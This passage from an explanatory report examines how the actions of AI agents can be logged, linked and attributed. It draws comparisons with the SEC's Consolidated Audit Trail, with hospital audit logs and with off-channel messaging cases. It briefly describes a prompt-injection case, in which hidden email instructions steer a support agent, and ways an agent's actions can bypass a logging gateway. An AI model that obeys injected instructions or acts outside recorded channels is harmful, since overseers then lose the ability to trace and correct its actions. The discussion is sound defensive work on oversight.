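The gateway checks the signature and the limits, sends the email, and copies the names into its log, so the delegation chain is recorded where the action happened. The example has no model version because the gateway doesn't need one to decide whether to send an email. The firm would have to record the version elsewhere.

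Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, provides the tokens. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, relies on it. The SPIFFE framework can give each running piece of software its own cryptographic identity. For longer chains, NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry the details of an authorisation from one party to the next and narrow the permissions along the way.

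A token can still leak, and most can be used by whoever holds them. If a thief used one, the log would name Lee and the support agent instead. Requiring the agent to prove that it also has a secret key makes a stolen token useless on its own. Tokens can also leak from the log itself, which NIST lists among the places where developers leave them unprotected, so it is safer to log the names and limits without the token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

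Even a well-protected token records only who had permission. Nian and colleagues observe that research on delegation has focused on permission, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. In one of their examples, Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log contains Agent B's call but not Agent A's request or the fact that the software chose the add-on during the run, so an investigator would start with the wrong agent and might never trace the call back to Agent A.

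They propose to measure such gaps by attribution completeness, the share of actions with a fully recorded chain. If a firm can trace 950 of 1,000 tool calls all the way back, its score is 95%. A high score can mislead, because the 50 broken chains may be the ones that run through outside suppliers, where disputes are most likely. Chains can also branch and merge, so when several agents contribute to one result, the investigator has to recover a network of hand-offs instead of a single line.

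### Current work on agent identity

The US government's main effort is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It began in February 2026 with a paper in which Booth and colleagues asked industry a list of questions, including how to bind an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reported in a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The centre plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

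The NCCoE's project on agent identity is unfinished. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI"), still invites comments. A follow-up post from October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discusses design principles. Federal agencies also have no unified system for identifying their own AI agents, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

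The NCCoE project is also limited to agents inside an organisation, where the operator can control both the agent and the systems it uses. For now, it leaves out the harder case of agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent placing an order with a shop. NIST says businesses may struggle even to tell such an agent from a human customer, especially if the customer it acts for has given it a password.

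The September survey holds that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that the action stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. It finds few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

### Attribution and blame

A firm might record every link in the chain from Lee to the mail gateway and still not know who is to blame for a harmful email. That record shows who passed on the instruction, but blame also depends on what each person knew, what they could have prevented and what their duties were.

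In an example from the hospital survey, an intern with no account opens a chart under a colleague's login. A perfect record would name the intern. But the hospital put the intern on the ward without an account, and a disciplinary board might reasonably hold the hospital more at fault than either the intern or the colleague.

With agents, the chain of authority can be correct at every link and still omit the cause of an action. Suppose a stranger sends the firm an email containing hidden instructions, and the support agent follows them. The chain runs from Lee to the agent to the mail gateway, and each had permission, but the stranger does not appear in it. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates the record of who delegated authority from the record of where information came from. An investigator needs the second record to find the stranger.

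Human approval does not settle who is responsible either, even though Ortiz's name is beside the approved email. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask for permission too often. If Ortiz had to approve hundreds of emails a day, some of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

The objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to leave out the chain. If the log contains only Lee's name, Lee is likely to be blamed by default and has no evidence to offer in defence. A chain that also records the limits set at each step can show where the task grew. If Lee asked the support agent to tell a customer about a refund, and the support agent told the email agent to send the customer's whole file, an investigator can clear Lee and the supplier of the mail gateway and focus on the firm that configured the support agent.

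This comparison fails when the original instruction is vague. If Lee had written "sort out this customer's complaint", sending the whole file might count as within the task, and the investigator would find no step at which an agent exceeded its limits. The firm would need a rule, set in advance, about who is responsible for the choices an agent makes under a vague instruction. The rule could name the employee who gives the instruction, the manager who deployed the agent, or the firm itself. The log could then record who held that role when the email went out.

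## Linking records across systems and in time

Each party to an action usually keeps its own log. In the example of the email to a customer, the firm that runs the support agent has one log, and the supplier of the mail gateway may have another. A single order to buy shares can leave entries at several brokers and exchanges. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator has to match related entries across the logs and work out the order of events.

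Before the CAT, some data sets used by US regulators had no shared identifier, or had one that was too coarse. The SEC warned in 2016 that staff might have to match these records by hand, which would delay an investigation.

### The daisy chain

One way to link the records would be to number each order at the start and have every firm pass the number on. The CAT's daisy chain instead leaves it to FINRA CAT, which operates the database, to join the firms' own numbers afterwards. The instructions for brokers are in the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), a manual of more than 400 pages. (The CAT NMS Plan is the agreement under which the exchanges and FINRA run the database.) In outline, the method has four steps:

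1. The first broker gives the order a number of its own and reports it, along with a code for the customer's account.
2. If the broker sends some or all of the order elsewhere, it attaches a second identifier, the routed order ID. It reports this ID next to its own order number, and names itself and the destination.
3. The receiving firm gives the order a number from its own system. It reports that number next to the routed order ID, and names the sender.
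4. FINRA CAT matches the two reports of the hand-off. After doing this for every hand-off, it attaches one CAT order number to all the events in the chain.

Neither firm has to learn the other's internal numbers. A broker's order number has to be unique only in combination with the date, the broker's identifier and the share or option, so two brokers can each have an order 802 on the same day.

The short codes that exchanges give their members cause more trouble, because two exchanges may give the same code to different firms. Brokers therefore have to put the firm's registration number in front of the code, as in 123:ABC. One firm may also have several codes, so the sender and the receiver have to agree on which to use. The CAT publishes a default code for firms that have no such agreement, but under the specifications, using it does not replace asking the other firm.

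### A split order and a broken link

Suppose that customer 7F31C asks Broker A to buy 500 shares of XYZ. Broker A sends 300 to Exchange X and the other 200 to Broker B, which passes them to Exchange Y. The invented reports might read:

```
1 | Broker A   | new order A-802                | buy 500, customer 7F31C
2 | Broker A   | A-802 to Exchange X as AX_0001 | buy 300
3 | Exchange X | AX_0001 received as X-52       | buy 300
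4 | Exchange X | X-52                           | bought 300 at $20.10
5 | Broker A   | A-802 to Broker B as AB_0001   | buy 200
6 | Broker B   | AB_0001 received as B-318      | buy 200
7 | Broker B   | B-318 to Exchange Y as BY_0001 | buy 200
8 | Exchange Y | BY_0001 received as Y-907      | buy 200
9 | Exchange Y | Y-907                          | cancelled 200
```

The routed order IDs link the reports of each hand-off, and each firm's own number links the events inside that firm. From A-802, FINRA CAT can follow one branch through AX_0001 to X-52 and the other through AB_0001, B-318 and BY_0001 to Y-907. All nine events get the same CAT order number, and a search for the customer returns both the purchase of 300 shares and the cancellation of 200.

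Suppose Broker B's software reports AB001 in line 6 instead of AB_0001. The CAT NMS Plan's website uses the same two identifiers in its answer to a broker's question, *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*. The answer warns that any change of format breaks the audit trail and leaves the sender's route event "Unlinked".

Lines 6 to 9 are still in the database, but they can no longer be linked to the customer. Broker B's reports don't restore the link, because a broker has to report an account code only when it originates an order or first receives it from a customer. A search for 7F31C now finds a purchase of 300 shares and another 200 shares that went to Broker B, with no record of what happened to them. If the 200 shares were part of a spoofing scheme, the search would miss the cancellation.

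Nian and colleagues' proposed measures of coverage and fidelity could miss this failure, since all nine events are present and every field has a value. An investigator might guess the match from the time, stock and quantity, but a busy market can have many orders for 200 shares of XYZ in the same second, and a guess is poor evidence in a disciplinary case.

According to the CAT NMS Plan's *Planned IM Tech Spec Update* (2020), the matching software removes leading zeros before comparing identifiers, so 0771 and 771 would match. The same update added an error code for cases where a routed order ID matches an order at an exchange but the broker has named a different destination. A specific error like this helps the broker find the mistake, whereas "unlinked" on its own could mean a typing error, a late report or an order that never arrived.

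Orders can merge as well as split. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one "representative" order and send that to an exchange. A single link from the exchange's record would then lead back to the broker but not to the customers, so the specifications have separate fields for linking a representative order to the customers' orders it combines.

### The processing timetable

Finding and repairing broken links takes time. In the timetable that the SEC sets out, T is the day of the trade and all times are Eastern:

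| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report the day's events |
| T+1, noon | FINRA CAT runs its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Firms send in corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

For brokers, a trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., so an order that arrives at 5 p.m. belongs to the next day's batch.

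Regulators used to get a first version of the links much sooner. The plan called for one by noon on T+1, and in 2023 the SEC moved the deadline to 9 p.m. The SEC then dropped the daily version to save money. Its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) made that change permanent and moved the final version from T+5 to T+6. The exchanges and FINRA had told the SEC that their regulatory staff relied on the final version anyway.

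Regulators can still request early links. Links requested before 4 a.m. on T+2 should generally be ready by 9 p.m. that day, and later requests take about 14 hours. The exchanges had proposed that only senior SEC officials could make these requests, but the SEC removed that restriction and gave regulatory staff at the exchanges and FINRA the same right.

The spoofing pattern described earlier takes about five seconds. A regulator who waits for linked data will see it six days later, by which time the trader may have repeated it many times and moved the profits. Linked data is therefore of little use for stopping a scheme in progress. Raw data arrives four days sooner and may be enough if the trader used one broker and one exchange, because there are few links to make. Regulators also have feeds from individual exchanges' order books, but a feed from one exchange will show only part of a scheme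 that spans two.

A six-day wait matters much less in an investigation that takes months, and the investigator gets corrected data in return. The SEC points out that the older Order Audit Trail System did not deliver its data until T+8.

Some records are never linked. Since December 2024, FINRA CAT has not had to link the quotes of options market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell options. Late reports are another problem because the rest of the chain may already have been processed. SIFMA has asked for changes that would reduce these "late to the lifecycle" errors, and the SEC is asking whether late data needs the same checking and linking as on-time data.

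A faster timetable would leave less time for corrections. The exchanges have suggested a version in which firms would receive notice of linkage errors only twice, at 8 a.m. on T+2 and again on T+3. A firm could still send a correction later but would not learn whether it had worked. Industry groups objected that this would make the data less accurate, and the exchanges did not formally propose it.

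### Clock error and the order of events

Within one chain, an investigator can often tell which event came first without using timestamps. Exchange X cannot receive AX_0001 before Broker A sends it. If the timestamps put the receipt first, at least one clock is wrong, and the two clocks differ by at least the gap between the timestamps.

Two unrelated orders have no such link, so the investigator has only the timestamps. Brokers must report electronic events to the millisecond, and the CAT accepts times down to the nanosecond. These rules set how finely a firm records the time, but they don't make the time accurate. If a clock is 40 milliseconds fast, its timestamps will be off by 40 milliseconds even when they are recorded to the nanosecond.

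Synchronisation keeps clocks accurate by regularly comparing them with a trusted source and correcting them. One such source is the Global Positioning System, whose satellites each carry several atomic clocks, according to an exchange's filing in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC's proposal of November 2026 would write clock tolerances into a federal rule. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Clocks that firms use only for manual orders and for reports that allocate shares to accounts could be off by up to one second.

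Even 50 milliseconds is enough to reverse two events. Suppose that Broker A receives a customer's very large order to buy XYZ, which is likely to push up the price. Fifty milliseconds later, Broker B buys XYZ for itself. An investigator suspects that Broker A leaked the order to Broker B. Broker A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and Broker B's is 35 milliseconds slow, so both are within the tolerance:

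| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A receives the customer's order | 10:15:02.400 | 10:15:02.440 |
| Broker B sends its own order | 10:15:02.450 | 10:15:02.415 |

In the records, Broker B acted 25 milliseconds before the customer's order existed. The investigator may well drop the case.

To see how large a gap is safe, let g be the true time from the first event to the second, and let e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub> be the amounts by which the two clocks run fast. The recorded gap is

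r = g + e<sub>B</sub> − e<sub>A</sub>

In the example this gives 50 − 35 − 40 = −25 milliseconds. If neither clock is wrong by more than δ, the recorded gap can differ from the true gap by up to 2δ. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, an investigator can be sure of the order of two events only if their recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. If both events are manual, the gap must exceed two seconds.

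The CAT's 611 billion events a day in 2024 would average about 2.6 million every 100 milliseconds if they all fell within the usual trading session of six and a half hours. Anyone reconstructing a sudden market fall such as the 2010 flash crash has to work out the order of events, and for many pairs the timestamps alone won't show which came first.

Manual orders need more than one timestamp. If a customer phones in an order and the broker types it up ten minutes later, the broker must report when the call took place, to at least the nearest second, and when the order entered the electronic system, to the millisecond. Without the time of the call, the order would appear to have arrived after any trades made in those ten minutes.

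The SEC's proposal would also make firms check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. These logs could matter as much as the tolerance, because investigators can use them to correct recorded times. If Broker A's clock was 40 milliseconds fast that morning and Broker B's was 35 milliseconds slow, the investigator can adjust both times and see that the customer's order came first.

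### Trace and parent identifiers for agents

Software engineers have their own method of linking records, which they developed for programs that pass requests to one another. The first program gives the job a trace identifier, and every later program copies it. Each step also has an identifier of its own and the identifier of its parent, the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry's spans have all three. For the email example, with the approval left out, the entries might be:

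```
trace 88 | step 1 | parent - | support-agent | task from j.lee
trace 88 | step 2 | parent 1 | support-agent | customer_db.query
trace 88 | step 3 | parent 1 | support-agent | hand email to email-agent
trace 88 | step 4 | parent 3 | email-agent   | send_email
```

An investigator who starts from the sent email can work back from step 4 to step 3, and then to Lee's instruction. In the case Nian and colleagues describe, the log contained Agent B's call to a service but not the request from Agent A that led to it. A parent identifier in Agent B's entry would at least have shown that an earlier request was missing.

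Unlike the CAT's order number, the trace identifier exists from the start, so the firm can find every step of a job while the job is still running and stop the agent before it sends the next email. With a six-day wait, a hundred copies of an agent could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone saw the linked records.

But the method works only if every program copies the identifier correctly. If the email agent's software started a new trace instead, its entry would read "trace 91, step 1, no parent", and the log would not show what prompted the email. This break is much like Broker B's AB001, except that the CAT has a daily process for finding such breaks. A firm could run a similar check each night for agents that started a job with no recorded instruction, and for hand-offs that no other agent received.

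Recording one parent per step is also not enough when an agent combines the work of several others. If a support agent writes an email using one agent's summary of the complaint and another's calculation of the refund, a mistake in the email could have come from either. The email's log entry needs a link to both, much as a representative order needs a link to each customer order it represents.

Synchronized clocks matter less within a trace, where parent identifiers already show the order of the steps, than between agents that have no contact but use the same data. Suppose one agent quotes a price from a file at about the moment another agent changes the file. If their computers' clocks differ by a second, the timestamps may make it look as if the first agent ignored the new price, even though it never saw it. A hash of the file in the first agent's log entry would show which version it read,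 even if the clocks were wrong.

### Hand-offs between organisations

Now suppose that the customer wants to return a faulty product, and the support agent asks a courier company's agent to collect it. The courier has its own software and its own job numbers. The two logs might contain:

```
Example Ltd | 14:09:10 | trace 88  | ask courier to collect parcel
Courier     | 14:09:11 | job C-501 | collection booked
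Courier     | 14:09:11 | job C-502 | collection booked
```

If the courier collects the wrong parcel, an investigator can't tell from these entries which of the two bookings came from the support agent. A shared trace identifier would solve this, and the web standards body W3C has a standard for passing one along in a web request. But the courier may not want to organise its records around an identifier from outside, and it has no reason to trust one. Anyone who learned the identifier could attach it to an unrelated request, which would then look like part of Lee's job.

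The daisy chain suits this situation better, because it needs only one identifier for each hand-off:

```
Example Ltd | 14:09:10 | trace 88  | ask courier to collect parcel | hand-off H-3307
Courier     | 14:09:11 | job C-501 | collection booked             | hand-off H-3307
```

Each company keeps its own numbering and doesn't have to show the other its internal records. If someone sends the courier a false request under the number H-3308, Example Ltd will have no entry to match it. As with two-sided reporting in the CAT, the comparison works because both parties record the same event.

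The companies would face the same small difficulties as the brokers. They would have to copy the identifier exactly and combine it with an unambiguous name for each company, in case another of the courier's customers also uses H-3307. If the courier's agent passed the job to a local driver's agent, that hand-off would need its own identifier, and the courier would have to record which job connects the two hand-offs. Without that record, Example Ltd could trace the parcel only as far as C-501.

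### What depended on a regulator

Brokers and exchanges adopted the daisy chain because they had to. Rule 613 requires every member of a US exchange to comply with the plan, and requires the exchanges and FINRA to enforce it among their members. A broker therefore has no right to leave out a routed order ID. Nobody has this kind of power over the courier, which may have good reason to keep poor records if it expects to be blamed for lost parcels.

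A regulator also imposed the central repository, the deadlines and the duty to correct errors. These are harder to reproduce by agreement than the identifier. Two companies can agree to log H-3307, but without a common repository their logs may go uncompared until there is a dispute, and by then one company may have deleted its entries. The SEC's proposal would change who runs the CAT but keep reporting mandatory. Randall reports that brokers and exchanges would send their data directly to the SEC or a body it designates.

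Even with this authority, the SEC has not fully standardized the reporting format. FINRA CAT accepts reports in a range of formats and has to convert them, which the SEC says can make the data harder to process and interpret. The SEC is asking whether firms should report in an existing industry standard such as FIX, the messaging protocol many already use for trading. Exchanges also label their orders differently. The CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) shows brokers how to fill in the matching fields for different exchanges. A new section was added in May to cover the Texas Stock Exchange.

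This is mildly encouraging for agents, because it suggests that records can be linked without being identical. Companies that disagree about what else belongs in an agent's log could still agree to record a hand-off identifier, the names of the two parties and the time. A large company could require these fields in its contracts with suppliers, and the designers of a protocol for connecting agents to tools could build them into every request. Either approach would leave gaps when an agent deals with a company outside the contract or protocol.

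A firm can also link its records to the courier's without anyone's agreement. When the courier's system accepts the booking, it will probably return a reference such as C-501, which the support agent's software can log next to trace 88. If the parcel goes missing, the firm can then ask the courier about that job, but it still depends on the courier to have kept the records and to hand them over.

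## Actions that are never recorded

If the courier's log has no entry for a parcel, Example Ltd can't tell whether the courier never collected it or collected it without recording it. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, will expose a changed entry. But if the software never wrote the entry, the chain is intact and the log looks normal.

Completeness, meaning that every relevant action appears in the record, is hard to measure from the record itself. If an agent made 1,000 tool calls and its log contains 980, its action coverage rate is 98%, but nobody can tell from the log that there were 1,000 calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of how many stages of a run the log covers. The measure cannot distinguish an approval that never took place from one that the software failed to record. They suggest that software may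 need to mark the start and end of each stage, and they regard the problem as open. An approval with a start mark but no end mark would look suspicious, but if the software skipped both marks, the run would appear to have no approval stage.

Numbering the entries has the same limit. A gap between entries 41 and 43 shows that entry 42 is missing, but an action that never received a number leaves no gap. An investigator needs evidence from outside the log to find it.

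### Two reports of one order

In US securities markets, when one firm sends an order to another, both are supposed to report it, so each firm's report can reveal that the other's is missing. If Broker A fails to report an order that it sent to Exchange X, the regulator can see that the exchange's report has no match and ask Broker A about it.

This works only where two parties have a duty to report. Customers don't report to the CAT, so when a customer phones in an order, the broker's entry is the only one. If the broker never makes it, the omission may go unnoticed until the customer complains. Even where two firms must report the same hand-off, both could leave it out.

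Trading firms object to paying for both reports. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, wants to end what it calls duplicative reporting of the orders and cancellations firms send to exchanges. Citadel wants the CAT to rely on the exchanges' data where possible. In its 2026 concept release, the SEC asks whether two-sided reporting is more accurate, which regulatory uses depend on it, and whether the answer should vary by product.

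However, the two reports are not exact duplicates. In the split order described earlier, only Broker A's report linked the exchange's entries to the customer. If the SEC drops the sender's report, it will need another way to link them.

### Instructions that only the receiver reports

The industry has already won a narrower version of this argument. Firms send orders through electronic connections called ports, and the receiver can configure a port to attach the same instruction to every order that arrives, such as "do not route", which tells an exchange not to pass the order on to another venue. The SEC's position was that both the sender and the receiver had to report a port setting if it communicated an important term of the order. Some firms and exchanges disputed this, and the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement. In 2023 it exempted senders from reporting six settings on exchange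 ports.

In October 2025 the Financial Information Forum asked for relief covering the rest. It argued that receivers already reported all the settings to the CAT, and that senders did not have them in their own records. To report them, every sender would need a daily feed from every firm it sent orders to, at a cost the group called "enormous". The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2026) accepted most of this argument on 23 January. Senders no longer have to report port settings, but receivers still do.

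The SEC acknowledged that regulators could miss some misunderstandings between brokers and exchanges if only the exchange reported an order's instructions. Suppose Broker A believes its port attaches a price-sliding instruction, which lets the exchange adjust an order's price to comply with market rules, but the exchange never switched it on. If the broker and the exchange both reported the instructions, their reports would differ, and a regulator could spot the misunderstanding. With only the exchange's report, the regulator would see an ordinary order with no such instruction.

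But the second report would have caught this only if Broker A had filled it in from its own knowledge. If it had copied the setting from the exchange's daily feed, the two reports would always match, even when the broker had expected something else. A second report is a useful check only if it comes from a separate source, which here would be the broker's request for the setting, perhaps made by email or even by word of mouth. So regulators probably lose less through the relief than they would by losing a full second report.

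On the same day, the SEC exempted from CAT reporting certain electronic replies to requests for quotes, those that require the quoting firm to take a further step before a trade can happen. If a trade follows, the CAT still includes the orders that led to it, but it need not include any record of misleading prices that a firm quotes this way and never trades on.

### Spoken orders and private messages

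Some trading still happens by voice on exchange floors. In June 2025 the SEC excluded floor brokers' spoken announcements of orders, and market makers' spoken quotes, from CAT reporting until 31 July 2030. The brokers' orders also exist electronically and still reach the CAT, so the missing quotes are probably the larger loss.

The exchanges and FINRA had asked for a permanent exclusion, but the SEC decided they had not justified one. The dispute was partly about cost. One proposal assumed that each floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee just to report to the CAT. The SEC thought there must be cheaper methods, since floor traders already carry handheld devices. It is now asking whether AI could monitor speech on the floor, and how to stop such a system from storing conversations that nobody has to report.

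A known exclusion does less damage than a hidden gap, because an investigator who knows that the CAT omits spoken quotes won't take a missing entry as proof that nobody gave a quote.

Trading records can miss business that staff conduct in private messages. US broker-dealers must preserve their employees' business messages, including those on personal phones. In 2021 the SEC began bringing cases against firms whose staff had done business "off-channel", on apps such as WhatsApp that the firms did not record. In its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions since fiscal 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024), which regulates US derivatives markets, reported that it had imposed a further $1.207 billion on 26 institutions since December 2021.

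Those figures add up to about $3.5 billion. Compliance Week's undated tally, *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*, gives nearly $3.6 billion for the two agencies. Several of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, paid $200 million each. Banking Dive reports that more recent CFTC penalties have been much smaller.

The SEC's present leadership has disowned the campaign, saying that the cases identified no direct harm to investors and misallocated the agency's resources. The lack of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the messages that would prove it may be among those the firms failed to keep, although a missing message does not itself show that anyone was cheated.

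The SEC had softened its terms before its leadership changed. In January 2025 it settled with twelve firms without requiring the remedial steps that had put earlier firms under closer supervision by FINRA. Apex Clearing, which had settled in August 2024, asked for the same treatment. The SEC voted two to one to refuse, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in August 2026 in *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission*.

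Investigators can sometimes find an off-channel message because, as in two-sided reporting, the other party may also have a record. A broker's message to a customer may still be on the customer's phone, and investigators can ask the firm for its copy. Messages between two colleagues are harder to find, because both may have reason to delete them.

A firm that uses AI agents has a similar gap in its records if an employee pastes customer data into an unapproved agent on a personal account. The firm could record every tool call by its own agents and still not know that this had happened.

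### Hospital systems with no log

A hospital may not know which of its systems keep an audit trail. In 2011, Cruz-Correia and colleagues interviewed IT managers at five Portuguese hospitals, which ran an average of 21 systems each. The managers could each name about one system that kept a trail. The researchers knew of at least one more in four of the hospitals. At one hospital, the laboratory system could keep a trail, but the IT staff had switched it off.

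The managers said that keeping audit trails took up disk space and slowed the system. They did not see it as their job to check who was looking at patient data, and only one hospital had listed audit trails among its requirements for new systems. These interviews are old, and storage is much cheaper now. But if nobody reads a log, a busy IT department can still switch it off without anyone complaining.

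Hospitals also have less outside evidence than markets. If a doctor prescribes a drug, the pharmacy's system should have a record of it, so an auditor can compare that record with the hospital's. But a nurse who reads a neighbour's chart sends nothing to another system and changes nothing in the chart, so the access log may be the only record. Privacy offices need the log most for this kind of misuse.

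A hospital can still run some checks:

- **Volume.** A ward that is treating patients should produce entries all day. If there are none for an hour, the logging has probably failed. This will catch a log that someone has switched off, but not a single missing entry.
- **Consistency.** Cruz-Correia and colleagues looked for actions that users appeared to take after logging out. In one patient-record trail, these made up 1.6% of actions. The log may have missed a later login or recorded the events in the wrong order. Only one of the seven trails had enough information for them to test consistency by modelling users' behaviour.
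- **Test entries.** The privacy office can open a fictitious patient's chart at a known time and then look for the entry. If it repeats the test in all 21 systems, it will also learn which of them keep a log.

### Four places to record an agent's action

For an AI agent, completeness depends largely on where the firm records the action. There are four main choices, and each one misses something:

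| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the model reports having done, and why | Anything the model leaves out, gets wrong or never learned |
| The software that runs the agent | Each tool call and the result returned | What happens inside a tool |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each request, including those it blocks | Actions that take another route |
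| The receiving service | Each request that arrives, by any route | Blocked attempts, and often the person behind the request |

An agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. A support agent might report that it sent a customer one email when a fault in the mail tool had sent the message twice. The agent would be reporting honestly, because the tool returned only "success". Its account may still help explain what it was trying to do.

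The software that runs the agent can log tool calls without relying on the model's description, since it passes the calls along itself. But one call can perform many actions. If the agent writes a short program that sends forty emails and uses a tool to run it, the log may contain only one entry, "run program", with the result "success". Saving the program would help an investigator work out what it was supposed to do, but not how many of the emails went out.

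A gateway would record each of the forty emails separately if the program had to send them through it, but it would record none if the program could connect directly to an outside mail server. The firm can make the log more complete by giving the mail password only to the gateway and blocking other connections from the agent's computer, which leaves the agent fewer ways to act without being recorded.

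Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint of this kind called Aegis, which examines each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis records the tool, the full inputs, the output, the time and the decision, and a delay this short is a poor reason not to record them. The tests covered calls that reached the checkpoint, so they don't show how many actions in a real company would bypass it. Aegis also records the immediate caller more reliably than the full delegation chain.

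The receiving service can record an action even if the firm's own software has missed it. But it never receives the drafts that the firm's policy check blocked, and its record may not show who gave the instruction if the service account is shared. Some actions have no outside receiver, such as an agent deleting a file on the firm's own computer. The nearest equivalent to a receiver's record is then the operating system's log, if the firm has turned it on.

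An action can also go unrecorded if the gateway sends an email and crashes before writing the entry. It is safer to write "about to send", send the email, and then write the result. If the gateway crashes partway through, the first entry will have no result, and someone can ask the mail provider whether the email was sent. The gateway should also refuse to act when it cannot write to the log, at least for actions such as payments, although a full disk could then stop the agent from working.

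A firm can look for some logging gaps before it deploys an agent. Nian and colleagues suggest scanning the code for tools that have no logging. The scan can find missing logging code, but it can't show that the logging will work when the agent runs.

### Counting the mismatches

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same actions and investigating the differences. For an agent, the natural pair is the firm's own log and the receiver's. Suppose that the gateway's log for March contains 1,000 emails from the support agent, and the mail provider's log contains 1,012. After matching them by message number, an auditor might find:

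| Result | Emails | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs, details agree | 985 | Normal |
| In both logs, recipients differ | 5 | A change after the gateway, or an error in one log |
| Only in the firm's log | 10 | Failed delivery, or a gap in the provider's log |
| Only in the provider's log | 22 | Another route, failed logging, or a stolen password |

The two totals differ by only 12, but there are 37 mismatches. Omissions on one side partly cancel those on the other, so the auditor has to match individual entries. The 22 emails that only the provider recorded are the most urgent, because the firm has no record of who or what sent them.

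The auditor can now estimate the coverage of the firm's log. Of the 1,012 emails known to the provider, the firm recorded 990, or 97.8%. There may also be emails that neither log contains. If each log misses emails at random and independently of the other, the expected number missing from both is

(10 × 22) / 990 ≈ 0.2

This is reassuring only if the assumption holds. If the agent sent some emails through a different provider, both logs would miss them, and the formula's result would not show the gap. The two logs also have to come from separate sources, as with the port settings. If the firm filled the gaps in its log by copying from the provider, the mismatches would disappear even though its own logging had not improved.

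Some differences between the logs are harmless. An email sent just before midnight on 31 March may appear under March in one log and April in the other, so the auditor should allow time for late entries before counting. The auditor should also repeat the count every month. If the number of emails found only in the provider's log jumps from 22 to 400 after a software update, the update has probably broken the gateway's logging or created a new way for emails to bypass the gateway.

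### Recovering responsibility without a log

Sometimes there is no log left to compare. A customer may forward an email that several agents wrote together, with no record of which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to work this out from the wording alone.

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In their method, each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely than others, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. An auditor who holds all the keys gives each token a score x<sub>j</sub>(a), which measures how well the token at position j fits the pattern of agent a. A single token proves little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens, starting at position t:

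f(t, a) = (1/w) × (x<sub>t</sub>(a) + x<sub>t+1</sub>(a) + … + x<sub>t+w−1</sub>(a))

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch of text. A sustained change in its lead over the runner-up suggests that another agent has taken over.

In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two ordinary language models, given only the text and the number of agents, assigned less than a third correctly. Older watermarking methods, which also hide a pattern in the text, assigned 74% to 84% correctly, so the improvement over them is modest on this measure. The hidden pattern did not significantly change the agents' scores on two sets of mathematics problems.

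Knowing who wrote a passage does not settle who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues therefore used a second set of data, transcripts of failed runs in which people had already identified the agent at fault. They removed the agents' names, and compared how often three automated methods picked the right agent with and without the hidden patterns:

| Method of analysis | Full transcript, no patterns | Names removed, no patterns | Names removed, patterns used |
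|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

Using the patterns restored a useful part of the accuracy lost when the names were missing, but the methods still identified the wrong agent as responsible more than three-quarters of the time. Even with the full transcript, the best method was right only about half the time. An investigator could use such a result to decide where to look first, but it would be poor grounds for blaming a supplier.

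The method also requires each agent to use its key while it writes, so an auditor can't apply it afterwards to text from an ordinary agent. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method covers only what the agents wrote, so an auditor might learn which agent drafted an email to a customer, but not whether that agent had also deleted the customer's file.

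## Protecting records against later changes

A complete log is of little use if somebody can change it afterwards without being noticed. That person might be an employee hiding a mistake, an intruder hiding a break-in, or the head of a firm that expects to be sued. The employee may have only an ordinary login, and the intruder may control only one computer, but the firm controls all its machines, so a protection that stops the employee may not stop the firm.

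### Access limits

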